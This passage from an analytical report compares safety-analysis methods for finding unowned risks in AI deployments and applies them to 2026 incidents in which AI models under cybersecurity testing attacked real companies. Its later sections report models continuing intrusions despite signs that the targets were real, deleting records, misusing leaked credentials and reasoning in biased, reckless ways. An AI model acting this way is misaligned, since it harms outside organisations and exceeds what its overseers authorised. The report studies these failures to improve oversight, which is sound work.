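Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA on a simpler structure with three controllers. They produced roughly 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about 30 types. In one type, "diffusion of responsibility", a controller assumes that another is dealing with a problem and becomes less vigilant. This is how the assumption that a control exists elsewhere would arise in daily work. In another type, someone knows the right command, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the command comes too late.

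The FRAM analysis covered six activities. One of them, setting and maintaining policies, affects how developers use the agent, how the agent works, how reviewers accept its code and how the company monitors it. This led to a pattern called correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, exceptions to permissions accumulate, review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a new model arrives. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and growing trust, and all reduce the margin of safety. Controls that should back each other up therefore weaken at the same time.

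In a related pattern, the company replaces the model and the agent's behaviour can change overnight, while monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. This is almost exactly what happens at the hospital, and Carlucci and colleagues found it by asking which activities depended on the model's usual behaviour.

Gradual drift could make the hospital's model change much more harmful. Suppose clinicians initially catch 90% of wrong doses. After months of mostly correct drafts they read less carefully, managers shorten appointments because notes take less time, and clinicians catch only 60%. With 400 notes a day and one wrong dose in every 500 notes, the number of wrong doses entering patient records rises from 0.08 to 0.32 a day. The model change then raises the error rate to one note in 100. If clinicians still caught 90%, 0.4 wrong doses a day would enter the records, but at 60% it is 1.6,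 which is 20 times the original rate.

STECA and FRAM complement each other here. STECA showed that the documents named nobody to keep certain policies up to date, and FRAM suggested what could happen if nobody does. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but they ran the three in parallel and recommend testing which order works best.

#### Gaps on paper and gaps in practice

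All the STECA findings concern what companies have published. A developer may well have an internal owner for each of the four actions and not have said so. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, and say that a company can close a gap either by disclosing the missing element or by explaining why its structure is sound without it. Each finding is therefore worth raising with the developer, but it doesn't show that nobody is doing the task.

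Combining several companies' documents can also hide gaps. If one developer names an owner for a duty and another does not, the combined plan may show the duty as assigned. To find its own gaps, a company would have to repeat the analysis on its own documents and practices.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards, as is normal for these methods. Their count of 50 findings therefore reflects one team's analysis and doesn't measure how incomplete AI governance is. The researchers also decline to rank the findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would require data that the companies haven't made public.

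The FRAM results are the most tentative, because the team inferred the drift from published descriptions of how the activities depend on each other and never observed anyone at work. The drift is therefore a hypothesis about what could happen. Testing it would require data over time, such as the number and age of exceptions to permissions, or the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summaries of such data and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence. They also had to modify FRAM because it normally assumes that technology behaves predictably, whereas an AI agent's output varies at least as much as a person's.

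Language models assisted with all three analyses. For STECA, they helped read the plan of operation and check findings against sources. For STPA, they proposed and grouped loss scenarios, and for FRAM, they suggested connections and drift patterns. People reviewed the output and discarded two of the early FRAM patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the models may have influenced which possibilities they considered, and they describe the scenarios and patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

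### From one organisation to several

The study covers a single developer. If nobody there maintains the access policy, the chief executive can appoint someone, but no one has that authority over the hospital's five parties.

The plan of operation is also harder to assemble, because parts of it may be in contracts, product manuals and approval papers, some of them confidential. An analyst has to read these together, since a duty missing from one may appear in another. This can also reveal parties that rely on each other, for example if the vendor tells customers in its manual to validate the tool's output and the hospital cites the vendor's tests in its approval papers.

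The party that writes a policy may not control what triggers it. The hospital wrote a rule that a new version number requires a new approval, but the vendor decides when the version number changes, and the developer decides when the model gets a new name. In STECA's terms, the policy has an owner, but the vendor and developer can make it ineffective without breaking it or even knowing it exists.

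The imbalance between widening and narrowing also looks different. The developer can give every customer a new model in one step. Unless the developer still offers the old model, the hospital can respond only by suspending the whole tool, which is safer than continuing to use it but more disruptive, because clinicians must then write their own notes.

FRAM analysts have to decide which activities to treat as a stable background. Carlucci and colleagues treated computing infrastructure and policies as background, but moved policies to the foreground when they studied drift. The hospital would naturally treat the supply of the model as background, even though the developer changes the model as part of its ordinary work. A sensible rule is to move an activity to the foreground if any party could change it during the period under study.

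Drift may be less correlated between companies than within one, since companies face different pressures, but it is also harder to see. The vendor might drop some tests that have never failed while the hospital shortens its appointments. Each would know about its own small change but not that the other had also weakened a safeguard.

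## How well do these methods perform when they are tested?

A worked example can show that a method is able to find an unowned risk, but not how often an ordinary team would find one. Measuring that requires several analysts to apply the method to a case with a known answer, and few such experiments exist. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* identifies the lack of evidence on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem for methods that study people and technology as one system. A method is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if its results match reality. Most available studies count hazards, risks or safety requirements in general, so their figures don't measure how often the methods find unowned risks.

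### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose two analysts each examine the same 50 safety tasks in the hospital's deployment. An expert panel with far more time has already established that 10 of the tasks are control gaps and the other 40 are in good order.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (real gaps flagged) | 8 | 6 |
| Misses (real gaps not flagged) | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms (sound tasks flagged) | 8 | 1 |
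| Correct all-clears (sound tasks not flagged) | 32 | 39 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The last row combines the four counts into one score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With *H* for hits, *M* for misses, *F* for false alarms and *C* for correct all-clears, the formula is:

(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) ÷ √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*))

For analyst A this gives (8 × 32 − 8 × 2) ÷ √(16 × 10 × 40 × 34), or about 0.51.

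Analyst B has the better score, but the hospital might prefer A's list. If ruling out a false alarm takes half an hour, A's seven extra false alarms add three and a half hours of work, but A's list also includes two more gaps that could injure a patient. A single score doesn't reflect how much more harm a missed gap can do than a false alarm.

The scores also depend on the panel being right. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Net-HARMS), Dallat and Salmon had experts re-examine the false alarms from a test of the method and found that they might be credible risks after all. This matters a great deal for unowned risks. If the panel never thought of re-testing after a model change, an analyst who did would be marked down for a false alarm instead of credited with a hit.

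### STPA against older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Twenty-one students were divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and two hours of working time, and each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

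| Average over three systems | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of real items that a method found. But they divided each method's count by the combined total from all three methods, which is why the row adds up to 100%. STPA's 44% is therefore its share of the requirements reported, and doesn't show how many it missed. The STPA groups wrote about a third more requirements than the FMEA groups but took about a quarter longer, so their lead per hour was only about 10%.

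The differences in the first row were statistically significant, but they are based on only nine group reports by people with little experience. The experiment also concerned what software should do, so it did not test whether the methods find risks that no party owns.

STPA and FMEA found almost the same number of hazards in a comparison with more experienced analysts. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 different ones. The paper's text gives the overlap as 13, but its detailed matching pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA ones. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found.

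Hazards caused by interactions between components are the most similar to those that arise between organisations. STPA found five of these, and FMEA found three of the same five and no others. This fits the expectation that FMEA is weaker at boundaries, but a difference of two hazards is slight evidence. Neither method found any hazards caused by human error, perhaps because the system involved little human input.

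The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. The FMEA list contained 19 hazards when counted in STPA's units, and STPA had found 11 of them, or 58%. If STPA found 58% of all hazards, and it found 22, the total is about 38. The two methods together found 30, so both missed about eight. This estimate assumes that the two analyses were independent, but hazards that are obvious to one analyst are usually obvious to another, so the true number is probably higher.

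One person carried out each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had five years of safety research, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, four analysts each applied a different method to a hypothetical workplace. The methods were STPA, FRAM, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL, which examines what happens when links in a network of tasks and people break. Measured against a benchmark analysis of the risks of manual tasks in general, STPA had the highest hit rate, the second lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. These results may also reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

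Nuclear engineers have compared methods on working designs. Koivisto (2025) applied STPA to the backup cooling system for a refuelling pool at the Loviisa plant in Finland. The analysis identified every hazard scenario in the plant's existing risk model, which engineers had built with several techniques, including FMEA. That is impressive for a single method, but the benchmark can't include hazards that all the earlier techniques missed. The Electric Power Research Institute in the US evaluated methods including FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA for digital controls in nuclear plants. It concluded that no method, as it stood, could deal with every hazard, and suggested combining two.

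The nine interviews by Engel and Duske did not measure how many gaps a RACI chart finds.

### Would another analyst find the same things?

Agreement between analysts matters because a hospital usually commissions only one analysis. If results depend heavily on who does the analysis, a report that finds no gaps may reflect the choice of analyst more than the deployment itself.

These methods have rarely been tested, and the results are not encouraging. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found weak to moderate reliability and validity for that method. STPA and EAST-BL did no better in a test where participants applied their method on two occasions. The STPA users listed the most risks, but the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. These tests covered risks in general rather than risks that no party owns.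 They measured whether each participant's results were consistent across the two occasions, and results from different people would probably agree even less.

When analysts disagree, they can find gaps that the others miss. In the Net-HARMS test by Dallat and Salmon, participants did poorly on their own, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' results. Suppose each of three analysts finds 60% of the gaps. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of the gaps, so together they find about 94%. If they all miss the same gaps, the pooled figure stays at 60%.

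Three people from the hospital's safety office would tend to miss the same risks, since none of them can see what the developer does. If the team had one person each from the hospital, the vendor and the developer, its members would have different blind spots. Combining their lists adds false alarms as well as real risks, so the team also needs time to review a longer list.

### What Google has reported

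In 2021, Google described a pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of its services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that Google judged the analysis would likely have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the outset.

That is a good result for a modest effort, but the figure doesn't include the total number of major incidents. Preventing four out of five would be remarkable, and four out of 50 much less so. Google also made the judgement after the incidents had happened.

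Later results are larger but less specific. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Google fixed problems before they caused an outage. But the total includes scenarios with "a wide range of impacts", and Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say how many were serious or how many later outages the analyses had missed.

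One of their cases does involve an unowned risk. A program at Google monitored how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than it had. In 2021 the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice, and the reduction caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage and adds that no engineer was monitoring the signs of the coming change.

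The delay was a control only if a person used it, and nobody had the task of doing so or the information they would have needed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA has since revealed similar problems in many other Google systems. This is the closest any of these sources comes to reporting that the method finds unowned risks in practice, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss give no number.

Analysing an organisational problem may take less work than analysing complex software. *STPA for Program Management*, a presentation from March 2025, covers an analysis of a Google programme that selects training materials on generative AI for the company's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to roughly 50 hours of work between them. The presentation describes the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". The hospital could spare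 50 hours, though its analysis would need people from five organisations instead of one.

Getting people to use STPA has been harder. Google began by training 40 employees in 2021. It later offered a three-day workshop that filled within days, but only about half of those who registered attended. Holthaus reports that most attendees enjoyed it but didn't then try STPA on their own systems. Choosing the right level of detail for the control structure was especially difficult to teach in two days. Laboratory results from trained participants may therefore overstate how much an organisation gains from sending staff on a course.

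### Language models as assistants

STPA produces a lot of text. A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 loss scenarios if each action leads to four. Writing the scenarios would take nearly 27 hours at five minutes each. Language models could do much of this work quickly.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. They gave it the losses, hazards and control structure of an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then rated the output.

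| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite three earlier tests with worse results. In two, about half or less of a language model's output was correct. In the third, the results were unreliable without human help.

The 98% for scenarios looks generous, however. The list of hazards included some from unrelated examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The raters accepted all 22 scenarios about these other hazards as correct and useful. That leaves 27 useful scenarios about the aircraft's own hazards, or 54% of the 50 scenarios. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen its worked answers during training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

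They measured how much of the output was good, but not how many important hazards it missed. A model could score 100% by writing 50 sensible variations on one obvious problem.

People had also drawn the control structure, which was the step that revealed the hospital's missing owner. If the finished diagram leaves out the developer, a language model can write hundreds of scenarios about the other four parties without ever covering the model change. A more relevant experiment would give the language model the contracts, manuals and approval papers of a deployment with known gaps, and count the missing duties and parties it found. Carlucci and colleagues used language models in 2026, but they did not run this kind of test, because nobody knew the right answers.

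Stronger models will probably write better scenarios than GPT-4o did, but someone still has to review them. Checking 320 scenarios at two minutes each takes almost 11 hours, and a tired reviewer may approve the list without reading it carefully.

### Hindsight and silence

Most of this evidence has two weaknesses. The first is hindsight. An analyst who knows how an incident ended also knows which party to put on the diagram, which command to examine and when to stop looking. For example, someone who has heard about the hospital's wrong doses will list "change the model" as a command. Almost any method, even a RACI chart, then appears to find the gap, because the analyst already knows what is missing and adds it.

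Hindsight also hides how hard it is to find the right scenario among many others. If the crucial scenario is number 217 of 320, a later reader will recognise it at once, but the team at the time would have had to pick it out and persuade someone to pay for a remedy.

The second weakness is that organisations rarely publish the gaps they find and close, because they have no accident to explain and it is embarrassing to announce that nobody had been testing a medical tool. Suppose 100 hospitals carry out an STPA, 60 find the missing re-test and fix it, and 40 miss it. If four of the 40 later harm a patient, the public record contains four incidents at hospitals that used STPA and no successes, although the method worked 60% of the time. Published case studies have the opposite bias, because they come largely from people who teach or developed the method, and an analysis that found nothing makes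 a poor article. Neither incident records nor case studies give a usable success rate.

Recording predictions before incidents occur would avoid hindsight bias. Mylius recommends that AI developers run a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the hazards that the company's current techniques have found, and track the cost. If the company also dated and sealed the list of hazards from the pilot, it could check which later incidents were on the list and which were missing. So far, applications to AI have mainly been demonstrations. Mylius's analysis of an AI agent that might steal code from the company developing it has no comparison group.

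### A fair test for past incidents

A sealed list takes years to produce results. Past incidents are available now, and they can still provide some evidence if the analyst follows rules that limit hindsight:

1. *Choose a date.* The analyst picks a moment before the incident and uses only what the parties knew then or could have learned by asking.
2. *Set the boundary by a general rule.* The rule must make no reference to the incident. One possibility is to include every party that can change something the system depends on.
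3. *Follow the ordinary steps.* The analyst uses the method as its manual describes it, without adding a convenient guide word.
4. *Find the step that forces the question.* A step forces a question if the analyst can't complete it without giving an answer. An empty cell for "controller" does this, whereas a blank sheet headed "other concerns" only allows it.
5. *Check that someone could have acted.* A correct answer prevents nothing if no party had the power to use it.

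Google's quota outage shows how the test works. Before the outage, engineers knew that the program could reduce quotas and that it waited several weeks so that a person could intervene. In STPA, "stop a wrong reduction" is a responsibility, so the analyst has to name its controller and the feedback that controller receives. The analyst would have had neither to name. Following the ordinary steps would therefore have led the analyst to ask who could stop a wrong reduction, as long as the diagram included people as controllers and not only software. Google could also have acted on the answer by assigning an engineer and sending that person a notice.

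An FMEA of the same program would probably have listed "receives a wrong usage figure" as a failure. But the team could then have entered the delay as an existing control and given it a good detection score, as the note-taking tool's vendor did with the clinician's check, and the control gap would have stayed hidden. A RACI chart would have shown the gap only if someone had added a row for reviewing pending reductions.

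Many verdicts will be conditional like these, and the condition should be part of the result. If analysts usually left suppliers off the diagram, "STPA would have found it if the supplier was on the diagram" is a much weaker claim than "STPA would have found it".

Two people should apply the test separately, because judgements about past accidents can also be unreliable. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared three methods for explaining accidents, including STPA's counterpart CAST, and found no meaningful difference in how consistently people applied them. A companion study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, concluded that such methods need more research before people can use them with confidence.

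Rules can't make an analyst forget a famous incident, but a language model whose training ended before the incident could do a second analysis without information about the outcome. The person assembling the model's documents would still know the outcome, and would have to include everything available on the chosen date. They would also have to include files from similar deployments where nothing went wrong, so that the test could measure false alarms as well as hits.

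## Would the methods have caught the open internet connection in the 2026 AI security tests?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the test environments. These environments were connected to the internet, although the developers believed they were cut off from it. The case suits the fair test for past incidents because the parties have published statements about it and the missing control, a check before each run that the network is sealed, is simple.

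### What Anthropic found

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure what it could do without them.

Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it searched. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. It attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither side knew about it until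 the review.

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs that their first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | Runs | What it did, in outline | Response to signs that the target was real |
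|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package and used credentials leaked by a system that installed it | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
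| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The January incident happened about six months before anyone at either company noticed the open connection. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew to be affected, and neither had detected the intrusion.

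### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) writes that its models were also supposed to have no internet access, and that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment.

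Meta followed on 5 August. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The model exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems.

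Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is the tester's account. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real organisation, but in this case they missed a little-known domain. The models' instructions gave the internal addresses where the simulated target could be found, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late, after hundreds of steps. The company had to distinguish them from ordinary test activity, which also consists of attacks.

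Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests before a model's release. It runs thousands of simulations in that time, and different experiments often use different settings.

### One scenario or several?

Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. But Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two statements conflict if "scenario" means the same thing in both and they refer to the same incidents.

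The most likely explanation is that they refer to different things. Most of Irregular's account concerns the test with the unlucky company name, in which a model plays a malicious employee. That scenario accounts for Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs and fits OpenAI's description of its own case, but it doesn't account for the software package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular later writes more cautiously that "most of the issues" came from controls on internet access, which could have affected several scenarios.

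The name match and the open network were therefore probably separate faults, and only the open network was common to all the incidents. A better check on company names might have prevented the attacks on the namesake, but the Mythos 5 incident would still have been possible. The missing control has to cover the network in every test.

### Criticism and an investigation still to come

In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The office asked which standards governed the isolation of the test environment, whether staff had followed them, and who at Meta may approve tests with reduced safeguards. These are questions about ownership that Meta had not answered in its short statement about Irregular's error. However, the office also described the models as making "successful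 efforts" to get onto the internet, which fits OpenAI's Hugging Face case better than the Irregular cases, where the connection was already open.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the news site Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter.

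Anthropic has also revised its first account. Its July post described stolen credentials and access to a database in the Opus 4.7 incident, and the September assessment adds that the model deleted records. Anthropic concedes that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong.

Nearly everything known about the incidents comes from companies with reputations to protect, so an outside account would be valuable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement, announced on 9 September, was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had not published its results by early December 2026.

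Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a company document from August 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research.

### Who was supposed to check the network?

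Anthropic calls the fault both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which suggest different mistakes. A misconfiguration means that someone meant to close the connection but set it up wrongly, while a misunderstanding means that two parties had different ideas of what the set-up was meant to be. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treats the fault as a misunderstanding, while OpenAI and Meta treat it as a misconfiguration.

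Irregular says its staff made internet access available unintentionally, but it also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. It promises to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

Neither version identifies who was supposed to confirm that the network was sealed. In July, Anthropic said that measures on both its own side and its partner's could have helped, including careful validation of all internet access paths. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It lacked other layers it needed, including processes for verifying that an environment was sealed.

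The check was probably an unassigned control, because no statement suggests that anyone had the task. It may instead have been a control assumed to be elsewhere, if staff at each company thought the other was checking. Separate interviews at both companies could show which it was. METR may be able to hold them at Anthropic, but the access Anthropic has described does not cover Irregular's employees.

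### Applying the fair test

The following analysis is this report's own. The test requires someone to repeat it independently, and nobody has yet done so. The analyst is imagined working at the start of January 2026, before the first known incident, and examining Anthropic's tests with Irregular. Irregular is included under the test's boundary rule because it controls the network.

| Method | Step that raises the question | Does the step force an answer? | Main condition |
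|---|---|---|---|
| RACI | Filling in a row for checking the network | No | Someone thinks of the row |
| FMEA | Scoring how likely anyone is to detect an open connection | Partly | The team doesn't rely on an untested safeguard |
| HAZOP | Applying "no" to the step "seal the network" | Partly | The step is on the list, and both companies take part |
| STPA | Naming who starts a run and how they know the network is sealed | Yes | Irregular's network is on the diagram |
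| STECA | Looking for feedback on isolation in the written plan | Yes | A plan exists and covers the test environment |

#### RACI

A chart drawn in January would probably have had rows for choosing the model, writing the prompt, building the simulated network, running the test and reviewing the results. Irregular would be accountable for building the network. Every row would have an owner, as in the hospital's first chart, but "check the network before each run" would be missing unless someone happened to suggest it.

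The meeting might still have helped, but only with luck. If the RACI chart had included a row for setting internet access and marked Anthropic as informed, Irregular would have had to tell Anthropic what the setting was. That could have exposed a misunderstanding, but not a technical mistake that Irregular hadn't noticed.

#### FMEA and HAZOP

FMEA works better here than in the hospital case, because the sealed network is a component with a defined function, and letting traffic out to the internet is an obvious way for it to fail. The team then has to score how detectable that failure is, which means considering how anyone would notice it.

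Suppose Irregular's engineers rate the severity at 9 and the occurrence at 3. If they expect transcript reviews to catch an open connection, they might score detection at 2, for a risk priority number of 54. If they recognise that nobody is checking the network, they might score detection at 9, which raises the number to 243. Only the second number is above the earlier action threshold of 100, so only the second score leads to a new control.

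The low score would have been a mistake. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The July search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 500 of those runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. Reviewers looking for any internet use, not only attacks, would have had better odds. But a direct test of the network could reveal an open connection before a model used it.

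The result also depends on which account of the fault is correct. If somebody set up the network wrongly, a component failed, and FMEA is designed to find such failures. If Irregular left the connection open for realism while Anthropic believed it was closed, the network worked as its builders intended, and an FMEA by Irregular might have listed no failure.

HAZOP deals better with a misunderstanding because the team has to agree on the design intent before it applies any guide words. If people from both companies had written down "models have no internet access", any disagreement should have emerged immediately. Applying the guide word "no" to sealing the network would then have led them to consider an open connection and the safeguards against it. If Irregular had done the study alone, it would have had to guess what its customer intended.

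#### STPA

Damage to the systems or data of people outside the test is an obvious loss in hindsight, but an analyst in January might not have listed it. Anthropic observes that a test range with only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

The analysis could also have started from a different loss, that of useful test results. Results are useless if they don't measure what a model can do under the intended conditions, and a model with unexpected internet access could look up solutions. Either loss leads to the hazard that a model can reach systems outside the exercise, and so to the constraint that nobody may start a run unless the network is in the agreed state.

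Naming the controller for this constraint might have taken some discussion, because Anthropic describes its partners as creating some of the tests and helping to run them. The feedback cell would have been empty, because neither company received a report on the state of the network. The empty cell would have appeared in step 2, so nobody would have had to find it in a list of several hundred scenarios.

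Step 3 raises the same question again and adds a second control:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a test run | No hazard, though the test is delayed | Someone starts a run while the connection is open | Someone starts a run before the network check has finished | Someone lets a run continue after the model has reached the internet |

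The last entry calls for live monitoring and a way to stop the run. Anthropic's runs involved between about ten and 34 hours of active work, which would have left plenty of time to intervene.

All this depends on Irregular being on the diagram, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company could easily leave out a testing partner. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which is close to the control the tests lacked. But Anthropic writes that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An STPA with the same boundary could have missed them too, even if the analyst followed every step carefully.

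#### STECA

Suppose the two companies had written a short plan with the sentence "The model runs in an isolated environment without internet access". The sentence doesn't mention a controller or a sensor, so an analyst using STECA's check for complete loops would ask who keeps the environment isolated and how they find out if it isn't.

The coordination check, which looks for mismatched beliefs, is even closer to what Anthropic reported. It would have worked for either version of the fault. If the network had been missing from the plan, the analyst could still have recorded that nobody was responsible for isolating it.

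Irregular's promise to document each set-up more clearly suggests that the existing paperwork was thin, which would have left a STECA analyst little to examine. The 48 to 72 hours available for each set of tests also leave little time for a new analysis. One analysis of the companies' standing arrangements could have been enough if it had produced a check for staff to repeat before every run.

### Could anyone have carried out the check?

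Irregular could test its own network, and Anthropic could ask for the result or refuse to supply a model without it. The basic test needs only a short script that tries to reach an outside address from the machine the model will use. The run starts only if the attempt fails.

A test from the starting machine would probably have been enough for the Opus 4.7 runs, where that machine had direct internet access. The same test might have found nothing in the Mythos 5 case, because the model reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. The check has to cover the other machines in the simulation and any route that a model could open during its task, so its owner needs time and a good knowledge of the environment as well as permission to run a script.

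Each of the five methods could have led to a simple "check the network" task, but none guarantees that the person given the task will test every route.

### How much was the models' own behaviour to blame?

Ownership of the network check is only part of the explanation, because an open connection doesn't make a model attack anyone. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and an alignment failure is harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task (recklessness).

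The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised real-world evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. Only telling it unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

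The other models behaved somewhat better. Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often in replays that included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own in the actual run but continued in most of the replays.

Anthropic's own decisions contributed too. Its prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. Without a reminder of the scope, Mythos 5 never stopped in replays. It stopped in 90% of them when researchers added a reminder immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic wrote the prompts and could have changed them, so it owned that risk. It also owned the risk created by leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, a decision it now calls a mistake.

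Still, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A sealed network would have protected outsiders from all four models, including the most reckless one. Better-behaved models would have reduced the harm but probably not eliminated it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time.

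STPA can represent part of this behaviour by treating the model as a controller. Its process model was wrong at first because Anthropic had given it false information about the network, and it stayed wrong because the model discounted correct feedback. An analyst in January could have written this kind of scenario, but would have had no good way to predict how strongly a particular model would hold on to the wrong belief. Anthropic's pre-release testing didn't predict it either.

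### Do the new practices name an owner for each check?

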